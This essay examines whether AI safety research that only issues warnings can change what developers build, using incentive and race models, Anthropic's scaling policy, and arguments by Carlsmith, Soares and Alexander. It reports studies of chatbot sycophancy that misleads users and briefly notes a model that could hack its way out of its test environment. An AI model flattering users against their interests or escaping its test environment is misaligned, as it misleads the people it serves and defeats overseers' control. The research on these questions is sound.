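# Can safety research that only says "this is not safe" steer AI development?

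## What is negative-only safety research, and what would it mean for it to steer AI development?

Negative-only safety research shows that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a way of building such systems, is dangerous, but gives developers nothing to use instead. People who worry about AI disagree about whether this research can influence what AI companies build, partly because they use a few basic terms loosely.

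Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, list accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems as examples of general capabilities. Outside safety circles, most people call capabilities research simply "AI research". Safety research aims to reduce the harm AI systems could do. It includes alignment, the attempt to get systems to pursue what their makers intend. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a similar definition in *What Is AI Safety?*. They also observe that the field has never agreed on its boundary, and that many of its members talk as if only catastrophes from future systems counted, which pushes work on bias or privacy to the margin.

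Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by what systems can do, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and the frontier moves as the technology advances. A warning about a frontier model can therefore arrive when its developer is already working on the next one.

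These definitions sort work by its purpose, which may differ from its effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Researchers can pursue it for safety, but people also prefer cleverer answers, so the training can make a model more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this kind of side effect a capabilities externality. They also note that pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, improves some measures of safety as well as accuracy, so capabilities work can affect safety too.

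### Warnings, methods and alternative designs

Safety researchers can give developers at least three things: a warning, a method for fixing a fault, or a design for a different kind of system. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter or validate users even when that means giving them false or harmful information, includes examples of the first two.

The warning comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from an internet forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases on average. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering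 chatbot were more convinced afterward that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those who got one that did not flatter. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A developer who accepted all of this would know that flattery was a problem and that customers liked it, but would still need a way to train it out.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) offer such a way in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They record a model's answer to a plain question, add a remark in which the user favours a wrong answer, and train the model to respond to the altered question as it did to the plain one. A variant trains the model's internal calculations to match across the two versions before the answer begins. Both methods reduced sycophancy in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and in smaller Gemma models. The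 first did so without lowering scores on a broad knowledge test, and on two of the Gemma models the scores rose slightly. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) split a model's training reward into five parts, including resistance to pressure and factual correctness, and cut one form of sycophancy by up to 17 points.

The methods don't necessarily address the warning, though. Irpan and colleagues measured whether a model drops a correct answer to a multiple-choice question when the user pressures it. Cheng and colleagues worried about models that endorse a person's conduct, where there is no answer key to train against. A model could well pass the first test and still have the second problem. So whether a fix exists depends on how broadly one defines the fault, and a developer has an interest in defining it narrowly.

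An alternative is more ambitious than a repair because it offers a safer way to get much of what the developer wanted from the unsafe system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies are taking a grave risk by building agents, meaning systems that plan and act on their own in pursuit of goals. It proposes instead a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. Scientists could use it to speed up research. A company that built agents anyway could use it as a guard, which would estimate the chance that an agent's next action does harm and block the action if the chance was too high. Scientist AI was still a research plan when the paper was published, and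 how well it could replace an agent depends on what the user wants. A laboratory looking for hypotheses about a disease might lose little by using it, but a firm that wanted software to do an employee's job would lose most of what it was after.

The same paper also contains a long catalogue of the ways in which people could lose control of agents. The catalogue would have been negative-only research if it had been published without the proposal. The label fits pieces of work better than it fits researchers, but some work is still hard to classify. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through the training of three open models and finds that learning from people's preferences is probably not the main cause, because sycophancy is usually well established before that stage. This is a diagnosis rather than a bare warning or a method, and a developer can learn from it to start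 with the choice of training data. Tests are also hard to classify, since a developer can adopt a test, if only to find out how bad things are.

"Negative-only" is a descriptive label, not an established term, and the idea has no single founding text. It comes up in informal argument, including on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. A user named agrippa asked in *agrippa's shortform* why a community that feared AI kept producing people who worked to advance it. One worry in the thread that followed was that safety research might end in the finding "this is not safe" and have no effect. Capability researchers might not care, or they might take the finding as a reason to continue their work, so as to be in a position to help with the safety problem.

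### What counts as steering

Steering means changing which systems developers build, how or how fast they build them, or the conditions under which they release them, compared with what would have happened otherwise. A company that gave up on general-purpose agents after reading Bengio and his co-authors would have changed what it builds. One that kept its plans but added consistency training to its next model would have changed how it builds that model.

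In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes capability restraint, which concerns the pace of development, from safety progress and risk evaluation. He cares about restraint because safety work takes time, and developers who move on before it is done may build something they cannot control. On this view, a warning that delays a developer by six months is useful even if the developer then builds exactly the system it had planned, provided that somebody uses the six months for safety work.

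*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies released the models anyway, with extra safeguards. The tests seem to have steered the conditions of release, even though they showed only that the companies could not rule out the danger. They evidently did not stop any of these companies from releasing its models. Someone who wants AI development to halt and someone who wants it to continue with better safeguards will read this episode in opposite ways, and some of the disagreement over whether warnings "work" is about which of these changes is worth having.

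The harder part of the definition is "compared with what would have happened otherwise". Suppose a company receives a warning in March and delays a release from April to June. If its data centre was running late and the model could not have gone out before June anyway, the warning did not steer development. Now suppose the company releases in April as planned, but its engineers, made uneasy by the warning, add a filter they would otherwise have skipped. The warning did steer development, though nobody outside the company could tell. The international report by Bengio and colleagues uses the same kind of comparison when it defines the marginal risk of releasing a model as the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning or the release, so one has to argue about it.

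A comment by the pseudonymous writer 307th shows how much depends on that argument. 307th defends the heads of the leading AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against people who wish they had stayed out of the field. These men have said in public that AI could be catastrophic. Without them, 307th reasons, the leaders would have been Google Brain (then a separate Google laboratory), Meta and the chip maker NVIDIA, whose executives would have told everyone that the danger was science fiction, and a total stop to AI development would now be less likely. This defense depends heavily on the choice of comparison. If Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is instead compared with an imaginary Altman who shared his critics' views and acted on them, the same record counts against him. 307th mentions that comparison too, but dismisses it as an excuse.

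Whether a warning steers AI development also depends on whether we mean one company's conduct or the whole field's. A warning may persuade one company to hold back while a rival goes ahead with much the same system, so the field may change very little.

### From a warning to changed conduct

For a warning to change what a developer does, several things have to go right. The warning has to reach the people who decide, and they have to believe it. Ignoring it has to cost them something. And they need something else to do. Failure at any one of these points may be enough to leave conduct as it was, and the odds compound: a warning with a 70% chance of getting past each point, once past the ones before, would get past all four about 24% of the time. (The figure is only an illustration. Nobody has measured these chances.)

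Reaching the right people can be difficult. In *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, 307th argues that when people who fear AI refuse to work on capabilities, they lose access to computing power, know-how and an audience, because the people who build the most advanced systems won't be interested in what outsiders write. Some safety researchers have also chosen to withhold their work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organisation, announced in 2018 that it would keep most new results internal by default, partly because it feared they would speed up capabilities. That policy may have been justified, but results kept internal cannot inform decisions made elsewhere.

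Whether people believe a safety warning depends on the messenger as well as the evidence. Steven Byrnes describes a safety advocate who accosts a capabilities researcher, accuses him of hastening the apocalypse and gets told to go away. Byrnes thinks the researcher will come away believing he has heard the argument and found it stupid, and will be quicker to dismiss a better version later.

A developer can believe a warning and still ignore it if doing so has few consequences. Sycophancy seems to be an example. Cheng and colleagues point out that flattery keeps users coming back, so companies have little incentive to curb it. Pressure to act on a warning might come from customers, courts, governments or the developer's own staff. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe) argues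 that without government enforcement, only the cautious companies will add the safeguards that researchers show to be necessary.

The last of the four conditions, that developers have something else to do, is the most contested. In one sense it is always met, since a developer can stop. But stopping means giving up everything the system was for, and a method or an alternative reduces that loss. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect future developers to decide on safety features by weighing costs against benefits, which gives researchers a reason to reduce those costs in advance. They also quote the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that in a crisis people act on whatever ideas are "lying around". If that holds for AI, a warning that changes nothing this year may matter a good deal after an accident, though its effect will then depend on whether anyone has prepared an alternative.

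Three claims about this are disputed. The first is that warnings alone change little, because developers can usually ignore them and have no safer alternative. The second is that people concerned about safety should do capabilities work, because it would give them the expertise and standing to make developers listen. The third is that capability researchers will take up safety themselves because, as Kaj Sotala argues in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position*, anyone trying to build a system that answers questions already has a reason to stop it from confidently making up nonsense.

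## Why might warnings alone leave development unchanged?

A developer that is neither wicked nor foolish may still ignore a warning because it has compared its options and chosen the one that benefits it most. A small model with made-up numbers illustrates how that comparison can go.

Suppose a developer would gain B from an unsafe system but believes it has probability p of causing an accident that would lose the developer L. A safe version would bring the same gain without the risk, but would cost an extra c to build. To the developer, the unsafe system is then worth B − pL, the safe one is worth B − c, and building nothing is worth 0. A warning raises p, a method for building the system safely lowers c, and a rule with a penalty raises the loss from building the unsafe system.

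Suppose B is 100, L is 1,000, and the developer initially thinks p is 2%. The unsafe system is then worth 100 − 20 = 80. A warning persuades the developer that p is 5%, which raises the expected loss to 50 and lowers the system's value to 50. If nobody knows how to build a safe version, the only other option is worth 0, so the developer still builds the unsafe system. A warning could stop this developer only by convincing it that p is above 10%, where the expected loss exceeds the gain of 100.

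If a safe version exists and c is 30, the safe version is worth 70. At 5% the developer switches to it, since 70 beats 50. The warning now only has to push p above 3%, because it has to outweigh the extra cost of safety rather than the entire value of the product. But the safe method would also have changed nothing by itself, since at 2% the developer would have kept the unsafe version, worth 80. Critics of negative-only research tend to mention only one of these two points.

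L also includes only the developer's own losses. When the harm falls on other people, L may be close to zero, so raising p makes almost no difference. The developer of a flattering chatbot may even gain from the flattery.

### When rivals cause most of the risk

Competition makes a warning less effective. Suppose an accident would hurt every developer, whoever caused it, and rivals cause 80% of the risk regardless of what this developer does. If the probability of an accident, p, is 5%, the expected loss is still 50, but 40 of that remains even if the developer eliminates its own share of the risk. The safe version is now worth 30 (100 in benefits, minus 30 for safety measures and 40 in expected loss), while the unsafe version is still worth 50, so the developer again chooses the unsafe version.

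| Situation | Build unsafe | Build safe version | Build nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning (p = 2%) | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| After the warning (p = 5%) | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| After the warning, rivals cause 80% of the risk | 50 | 30 | −40 |
| The same, with a fine of 25 for building unsafe | 25 | 30 | −40 |

Any fine above 20 reverses the choice. If regulators caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to be above 40. A method that brought c below 10 would also reverse the choice, without a regulator. To reverse it, a warning would have to push p above 15%, or above 50% if there were no safe version.

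*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme case in which two developers race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to deploy wins a prize V and pays a cost I. The system is safe with probability π; otherwise it ruins both developers, and each loses D. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The advantage of deploying first is therefore πV − I, which does not depend on D.

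In an invented example, a system has a 90% chance of being safe (π), and a catastrophe would cost each developer 1,000 (D). Leading costs 10 (I) and wins a prize of 50 (V) if the system is safe. The leader then expects to lose 65 and the follower 100, so each would rather lead, even at an expected loss. If D doubles, they expect to lose 165 and 200, and leading is still better by 35. A warning that the catastrophe would be twice as bad therefore doesn't change their choice. A warning that it's more likely has slightly more effect, because a system that fails wins no prize, but lowering π to 80% only cuts the advantage of leading from 35 to 30. Tan calls the conditions under which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as D grows.

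Warnings can even make a developer hurry if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, because a greater fear of catastrophe gives it more reason to lead. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. Leading is now better by 135, and doubling D, the loss from a catastrophe, raises that to 235.

These results depend on strong assumptions, chiefly that the rival will deploy if you don't and that second place is worth nothing. Tan contrasts them with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers who have not yet started racing can settle on mutual restraint if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. A warning about severity may therefore have more effect before a race than during one. Tan proposes making developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate, and sharing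 the prize. Neither remedy is a warning, although whoever issues the certificates would need to know what is dangerous.

People's behaviour in a race may also depend on whether they are winning. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers recruited online played two-player races. They chose safe or unsafe development in each round and could see how far ahead their opponent was. The maximum risk of a private setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. Falling behind drove players to unsafe choices. An online game is weak evidence of how company boards behave, but it suggests that the leading company and the one in third place may respond differently to the same warning.

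Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, a view that also suits their companies' interests.

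The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The model above would also predict restraint in these situations, because rivals contribute little of the risk and Anthropic's own restraint would remove most of what is left.

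### Offering a way to continue

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, wrote *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* when public alarm about AI was new. He thought people were splitting into pessimists, who wanted progress to slow or stop, and optimists, who dismissed the dangers. Solutionism is his name for acknowledging a risk and then working out what to do about it. He regards safety as part of technological progress. Early cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation. People fixed these problems only after they had caused harm, and Crawford wants more of that work done in advance. In a later book chapter, *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he lists rogue AI with pollution and radiation among the problems created by progress.

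Crawford's political argument is that worried people look for something to do. Unless someone offers them a solution that lets AI development continue, he writes, "some other program will be adopted". He feared that warnings would have too much effect, because a frightened public with no better option might accept rules that stalled AI for decades, as he believes happened with nuclear power. People often cite this sort of reasoning against those who only warn, but it isn't quite an argument that warnings have no effect.

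Crawford's forecast had not come true by February 2026, at least in the United States. In the post announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) complained that governments had moved slowly, that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that talk of safety had yet to gain much traction at the federal level. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which is far milder than what Crawford had in mind. His forecast may yet come true after a serious accident, but by February 2026 warnings alone had mostly produced neither a solution nor a ban.

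Crawford was also addressing people who dismiss AI risk. When a reader of the Progress Forum version, *Will AI kill us all?*, objected that it didn't engage with those who expect AI to kill everyone, Crawford answered that he hadn't written it for them. Their reply is that a "solution" may be to halt until someone finds a safe method. Whether they are right depends on how hard the problem is. If almost any sensible precaution works, developers can carry on while monitoring safety. If the first ten ideas are likely to fail for subtle reasons and a single mistake could be fatal, it makes more sense to stop the fastest developers and let a careful institution proceed slowly. Chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air, but if the chemistry had been harder, the right solution to a shortage might have included rationing as well as a huge research programme.

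I think this reply succeeds against the claim that anyone who proposes a halt has nothing constructive to offer.

For an individual developer, a halt is a safe version that gives up all of B. In the model, a developer without rivals would choose it only if p exceeded 10%, and one whose rivals caused 80% of the risk only if p exceeded 50%. Few companies would therefore choose a halt for themselves, though governments could take up the proposal. A later section covers other arguments for restraint.

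### Choosing the adviser

So far the developer has had a single estimate of p. A real company head hears many estimates, and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argues that the head can therefore pick the adviser whose view lets him proceed. The advisers may all be sincere when this happens, and the head may honestly find the reassuring one more sensible.

Suppose five advisers put p at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Their average is 5%, which would be enough to make the developer switch to the safe version at a cost of 30. But the head listens to the adviser who said 1% and builds the unsafe system. If a new study then leads the other four to raise their estimates to 10%, the average rises above 8% but the decision stays the same. On this argument, a warning matters only if it moves the least worried adviser whom the head can still take seriously, so one result that is very hard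 to dismiss may have more influence than another ten alarming papers.

Evidence about AI often leaves developers room to choose how to interpret it. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" over biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Slower laboratory trials have not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models have been released by the time they finish. Anthropic says it took the cautious reading and added safeguards, which counts against Wentworth's argument. But it also says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and cautious advice is easier to follow when it requires little sacrifice. The same uncertainty weakened Anthropic's case for action by other companies and governments.

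An adviser who offers an alternative is more likely to be heard, because the head is biased toward views that let him proceed, and "build it this way instead" is one of them. This may be the best argument for pairing warnings with methods. Another remedy is to have someone else choose the adviser. Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, has had the power to approve the reviewers. This is a partial fix, because the company still chooses them.

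### Findings that slow only cautious companies

Even if some company heads listen, the result may be worse than if none of them had. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum post from 2026, reaches this conclusion from four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
2. Companies with higher safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
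3. Reckless companies are more likely than cautious ones to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies adopt more of the standards that outside researchers propose than reckless companies do.

Suppose researchers keep showing that AI needs more safeguards, but no government enforces them. Cautious companies slow down to add the safeguards, which lets reckless companies pull ahead. Investors then back the leaders, whose better models also help build the next ones, until the cautious companies have little influence. The post compares this with a world where research and policy are both weak. Caution slows companies less there, and a lucky breakthrough could put a cautious company in front. The best outcome comes from strong research and strong policy, because failed safety checks then slow every company and leave time to solve the remaining problems.

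The argument depends mostly on the claim that caution slows a company down, which the post calls perhaps its weakest premise. Testing uses computing power, a failed test can mean retraining a model, and a careful company may turn down profitable contracts. The post gives the example of Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, after which the government designated the company a supply chain risk and federal contractors could not use its products. But that harm came from refusing a customer and had little to do with adopting outside researchers' findings. The post also concedes that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, so the handicap looks small so far.

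Anthropic says the safeguards it introduced alone in May 2025, mainly filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, did not cost it much, but it expects later ones to be harder. For example, stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is currently impossible, according to the research organisation RAND, and would probably require help from national security agencies. Developers may therefore find it too hard or expensive to add safeguards alone as models become more dangerous, which is also when safeguards would matter most.

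Whether a small handicap grows depends on whether leaders improve faster. If two companies each need six months to produce a new generation of models, and safety work adds a month to one company's cycle, that company will be about five months behind after three years. That delay is a nuisance but doesn't make the company obsolete. The post's argument requires a lead to speed up further progress, through investment or through AI that helps build better AI, but the post offers intuition for this and little evidence.

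The evidence that developers adopt safety measures unevenly is mixed. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies later added filters like its own, though no law required them to. But "some companies" implies that others didn't, and companies with similar frameworks can differ greatly in practice. Competitors could also copy these frameworks and filters, so their spread is a poor guide to what happens to a finding that merely says a system is unsafe.

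The remaining claim, that reckless companies are more dangerous, is close to true by definition, but it is hard to tell which companies are reckless. A company that takes the risk seriously and trusts itself more than its rivals has the motive to race that Tan describes, so it may be neither slow nor safe. A cautious company that fears falling behind could also become less cautious, a possibility the post leaves out. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause looks more like this than like a careful company slowing down until it is irrelevant. Either way, if only some companies act on a finding, it constrains even those companies only weakly.

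The argument applies to warnings more than to methods. A method that makes safety testing cheaper reduces the handicap, as the post acknowledges, and gives less careful companies a reason to adopt it too. But methods can backfire in a different way. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that a developer may accept more risk than is good for society while still refusing to go above some limit. Suppose that in the model p is 12% and there is no fully safe version. Given only a warning, the developer builds nothing, because it would expect to lose 120 to gain 100. If someone then finds a partial fix that costs 5 and reduces p to 8%, the system is worth 15 to the developer, who builds it. If society would lose 10,000 in an accident, the fix has exposed it to an expected loss of 800.

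The post's remedy is more lobbying and policy work. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* takes a similar view, and notes that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. In the incentive model, a rule works by raising the loss, but real rules can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it, and finds that a weak minimum standard can leave the two investing less in safety than they would with no standard. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition between specialist firms and bargaining over fees, and finds that minimum standards then raise investment. Strict standards also cut profits in that model, and could drive the general-purpose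 provider out of the market. So a finding that leads to a rule may help a great deal or do some harm, depending on how strict the rule is and whom it binds.

### Conscience, reputation and staff

The incentive model assumes that a developer weighs only its own gains and losses, but the people who run companies may also care about strangers. In the model, if a company head's conscience doubled L to 2,000, the unsafe system would be worth nothing to him at a p of 5%, and a slightly stronger warning would stop him even without a safe version. Conscience is the most direct way for a bare warning to work, but it is unreliable, because a worried head who trusts his own company more than its rivals may decide that his conscience requires him to beat them.

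Reputation can give a developer a reason to prevent harm that it would otherwise ignore. In Tsoy's model, the general-purpose provider suffers no reputational damage itself, but it invests in safety because its business customers do and will pay for a safer product. A travel agency, for example, doesn't want its chatbot giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider may still invest too little, since it doesn't collect the full benefit. Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors like this. Catastrophes are different, because no long run of small failures shows customers beforehand which supplier to avoid. Pressure from investors is also doubtful, according to the 2026 post, because investors who feared a safety disaster would be funding more safety work and pushing for rules.

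A published warning can raise L as well as p. If an accident follows, the developer can't say that nobody could have foreseen it, so customers, journalists and courts may treat the developer more harshly. A warning can therefore have some influence even on a developer who doesn't believe it.

Staff can harm a developer by resigning, even before any accident happens. Tan notes that several safety researchers resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. In the version of the model with rivals, departures that caused the developer a loss of more than 20 would have the same effect as the fine. The size of the loss depends largely on who leaves. Losing engineers it can't replace would hurt the developer and might make it reconsider. But if the people who leave are the ones who had been urging caution, the developer might lose very little, and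 its head would be left with advisers who object less.

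## What is the case for warning and refusing without offering an alternative?

Some people refuse to do any capabilities research and don't think they owe AI companies an alternative. A chemist who won't make nerve gas has no duty to suggest a better weapon. Similarly, they think that if an AI system might kill everyone, people shouldn't build it, and that the lack of a safe version is a further reason not to.

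In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it "highly anti-social" to push the frontier of AI capabilities with current methods, and he asked everyone doing so deliberately, for its own sake, to stop. He expects that if people build artificial general intelligence before they understand what they are doing, it will kill everyone at once.

Soares asked only for a temporary stop, since he thinks people must build such AI eventually. He exempted alignment researchers whose work sometimes advances capabilities as an unwelcome side effect. He offered companies no alternative, but he suggested that researchers instead study how existing AI systems do what they do, preferably with people at other organisations who promise not to use the results to push the frontier too soon.

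One reader replied that the exemption defeated the request, because anyone likely to see the request would already consider their effect on capabilities an unwelcome side effect. That is too strong, since plenty of people openly think faster progress is good. But Soares expected some people who just want to do capabilities research to call it alignment, and he offered no test for telling the two apart. Another commenter proposed testing whether a technique improves scores for safety, general ability, or both.

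Other readers thought delay was the wrong goal. One wrote that the goal should be for alignment to advance faster than capabilities, so work that speeds up both can be worthwhile if it helps alignment more. A bolder version of this objection is that capabilities research is safer now than later. If everyone waits until computers are faster and neuroscience has advanced, progress may come too suddenly for anyone to turn the new understanding into alignment work. The reply was that this requires guessing which obstacles AI will meet and in what order, which nobody does well. One reader asked why the request would have any effect, "given that China exists".

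### Activists and oil companies

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked whether people worried about AI should go further and treat the companies as opponents. He imagined a single "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists went to the same parties and an activist might move into the coal business. He thought AI safety worked much like that, with two of its biggest teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI. Yet many safety researchers believed that AI could end the world and that their best hope was to delay it. They could have lawfully copied real environmental activists by being a little colder to friends who took jobs making AI more capable and by campaigning for rules that would hobble the industry.

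Alexander gave several reasons why people worried about AI safety mostly hadn't turned on the AI companies. They had helped to start and fund the leading ones. A campaign of shame would do most damage to the companies most susceptible to it, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give the lead to Facebook or China. Safety researchers also had a lot to lose, because the companies paid for safety teams, gave them the latest models and were willing to discuss a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Future safety researchers would have to come largely from among ordinary AI researchers, who might begin to see the safety movement the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Alexander thought the case for turning on the companies was slim.

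Alexander asked whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He made the dates up, but the answer depends heavily on how far apart they are. Suppose that with today's knowledge OpenAI would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and Facebook 40%. Four extra years would then be worth having if safety research cut the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points a year. With a thirty-year delay, more than a third of a point a year would be enough. Alexander granted that a gap between 2030 and 2060 might allow so much progress in alignment that even sceptical companies would pay attention.

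People who depend on the AI companies' goodwill may also warn less loudly. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among common reasons for not trying to slow AI, the worry that agitation would betray capabilities researchers, whose goodwill keeps safety on the agenda inside the laboratories. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, recalls in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that he once voted down a forum post about the safety community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

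Environmental activists who oppose oil can tell people to buy solar panels, but someone who thinks that nobody knows how to build advanced AI safely has no similar alternative to recommend and can only ask people to wait.

### What waiting is for

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, has made the most detailed case for waiting. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) describes three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely, risk evaluation is the ability to forecast how dangerous a given step would be, and capability restraint is the ability to hold back development until it is safe to continue. He imagines explorers in a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is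 the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

Research that only identifies what is unsafe can't show developers how to build safe AI. But developers who have it are still better off than those who continue without knowing the dangers, as long as they are able to stop.

In his 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith challenges people who reject stopping. If they admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, and they still refuse to slow down, their plan for those scenarios is to die. He doesn't think this settles the matter, because even if everyone observed a delay, people would go on dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might cure, and civilisation would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

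Carlsmith compares these losses with the benefits of delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He finds a reduction of that size easy to believe for each of the first few years, while researchers are solving the easier problems, and harder to believe for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose analysis Carlsmith discusses, counts only the interests of people now alive and accepts a few years of delay at most.

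On this argument, the value of waiting depends on how fast the risk falls rather than how high it is. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a year's pause leaves that chance unchanged, the pause gives everyone one more year of life but does not make the eventual outcome safer. Someone who only warns therefore relies on others to look for the alternative. Carlsmith disagrees with those who want the safety community to drop technical work and campaign for a ban.

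Restraint could also do harm. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing it worldwide would concentrate power, for example by merging AI development into one giant project or by giving one country the military means to police the rest. Democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states that ignored the rules or used the time to catch up. A badly run effort could provoke a backlash without improving safety. Developers might also accumulate chips and ideas during a pause and then advance suddenly when it ended, a problem known as an overhang.

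Another fear is that the pause would never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is a considerable chance society would slide into what is effectively a permanent ban. Soares and Carlsmith would both count that as a failure, since they want people to build advanced AI eventually. But it would trouble them less than it would trouble someone who thinks the danger is small.

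### "Someone else will build it"

People who reject refusal altogether often say that it changes nothing. They argue that if one researcher turns down a job, someone equally able will take it, and the only difference may be that the replacement cares less about safety. Founders have applied this reasoning to whole companies. Sam Altman wrote in an email to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Readers quote the email in the comments on Ngo's first post in the series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*.

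Bau (2026), who describes himself as a big believer in Anthropic and its staff, writes in *Dario's weird race to the top* that the company's rationale for building dangerous AI before someone less careful does has always sounded odd to him, "Convenient, even." When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, he thought the gesture was theatre, because OpenAI had nothing to lose. He changed his view of self-restraint in April 2026, when Anthropic held back a preview of its Mythos model after finding that it could hack its way out of its test environment. The episode gives some support to Anthropic's rationale, because a less careful company might have released the model, but it also supports Bau's suspicion of it, because Anthropic built the model.

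The argument assumes that rivals will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Carlsmith questions this with an example of a race between two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To compare these outcomes, we can assign invented values to the worlds in which people survive: 100 if your country leads, 20 if the rival leads, and 60 if neither dominates. We also assume that if both rush, each is equally likely to win and the race adds no further risk.

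| Expected value to you | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 54 | 8 |
| You rush | 50 | 29 |

You do best by matching the rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they don't trust the others to stay. Here, announcing that the rival is bound to rush can cause the race. But the result is sensitive to the payoffs. If you valued a world led by your rival at less than about 11, and the shared world still fell halfway between, you would rush even against a slow rival.

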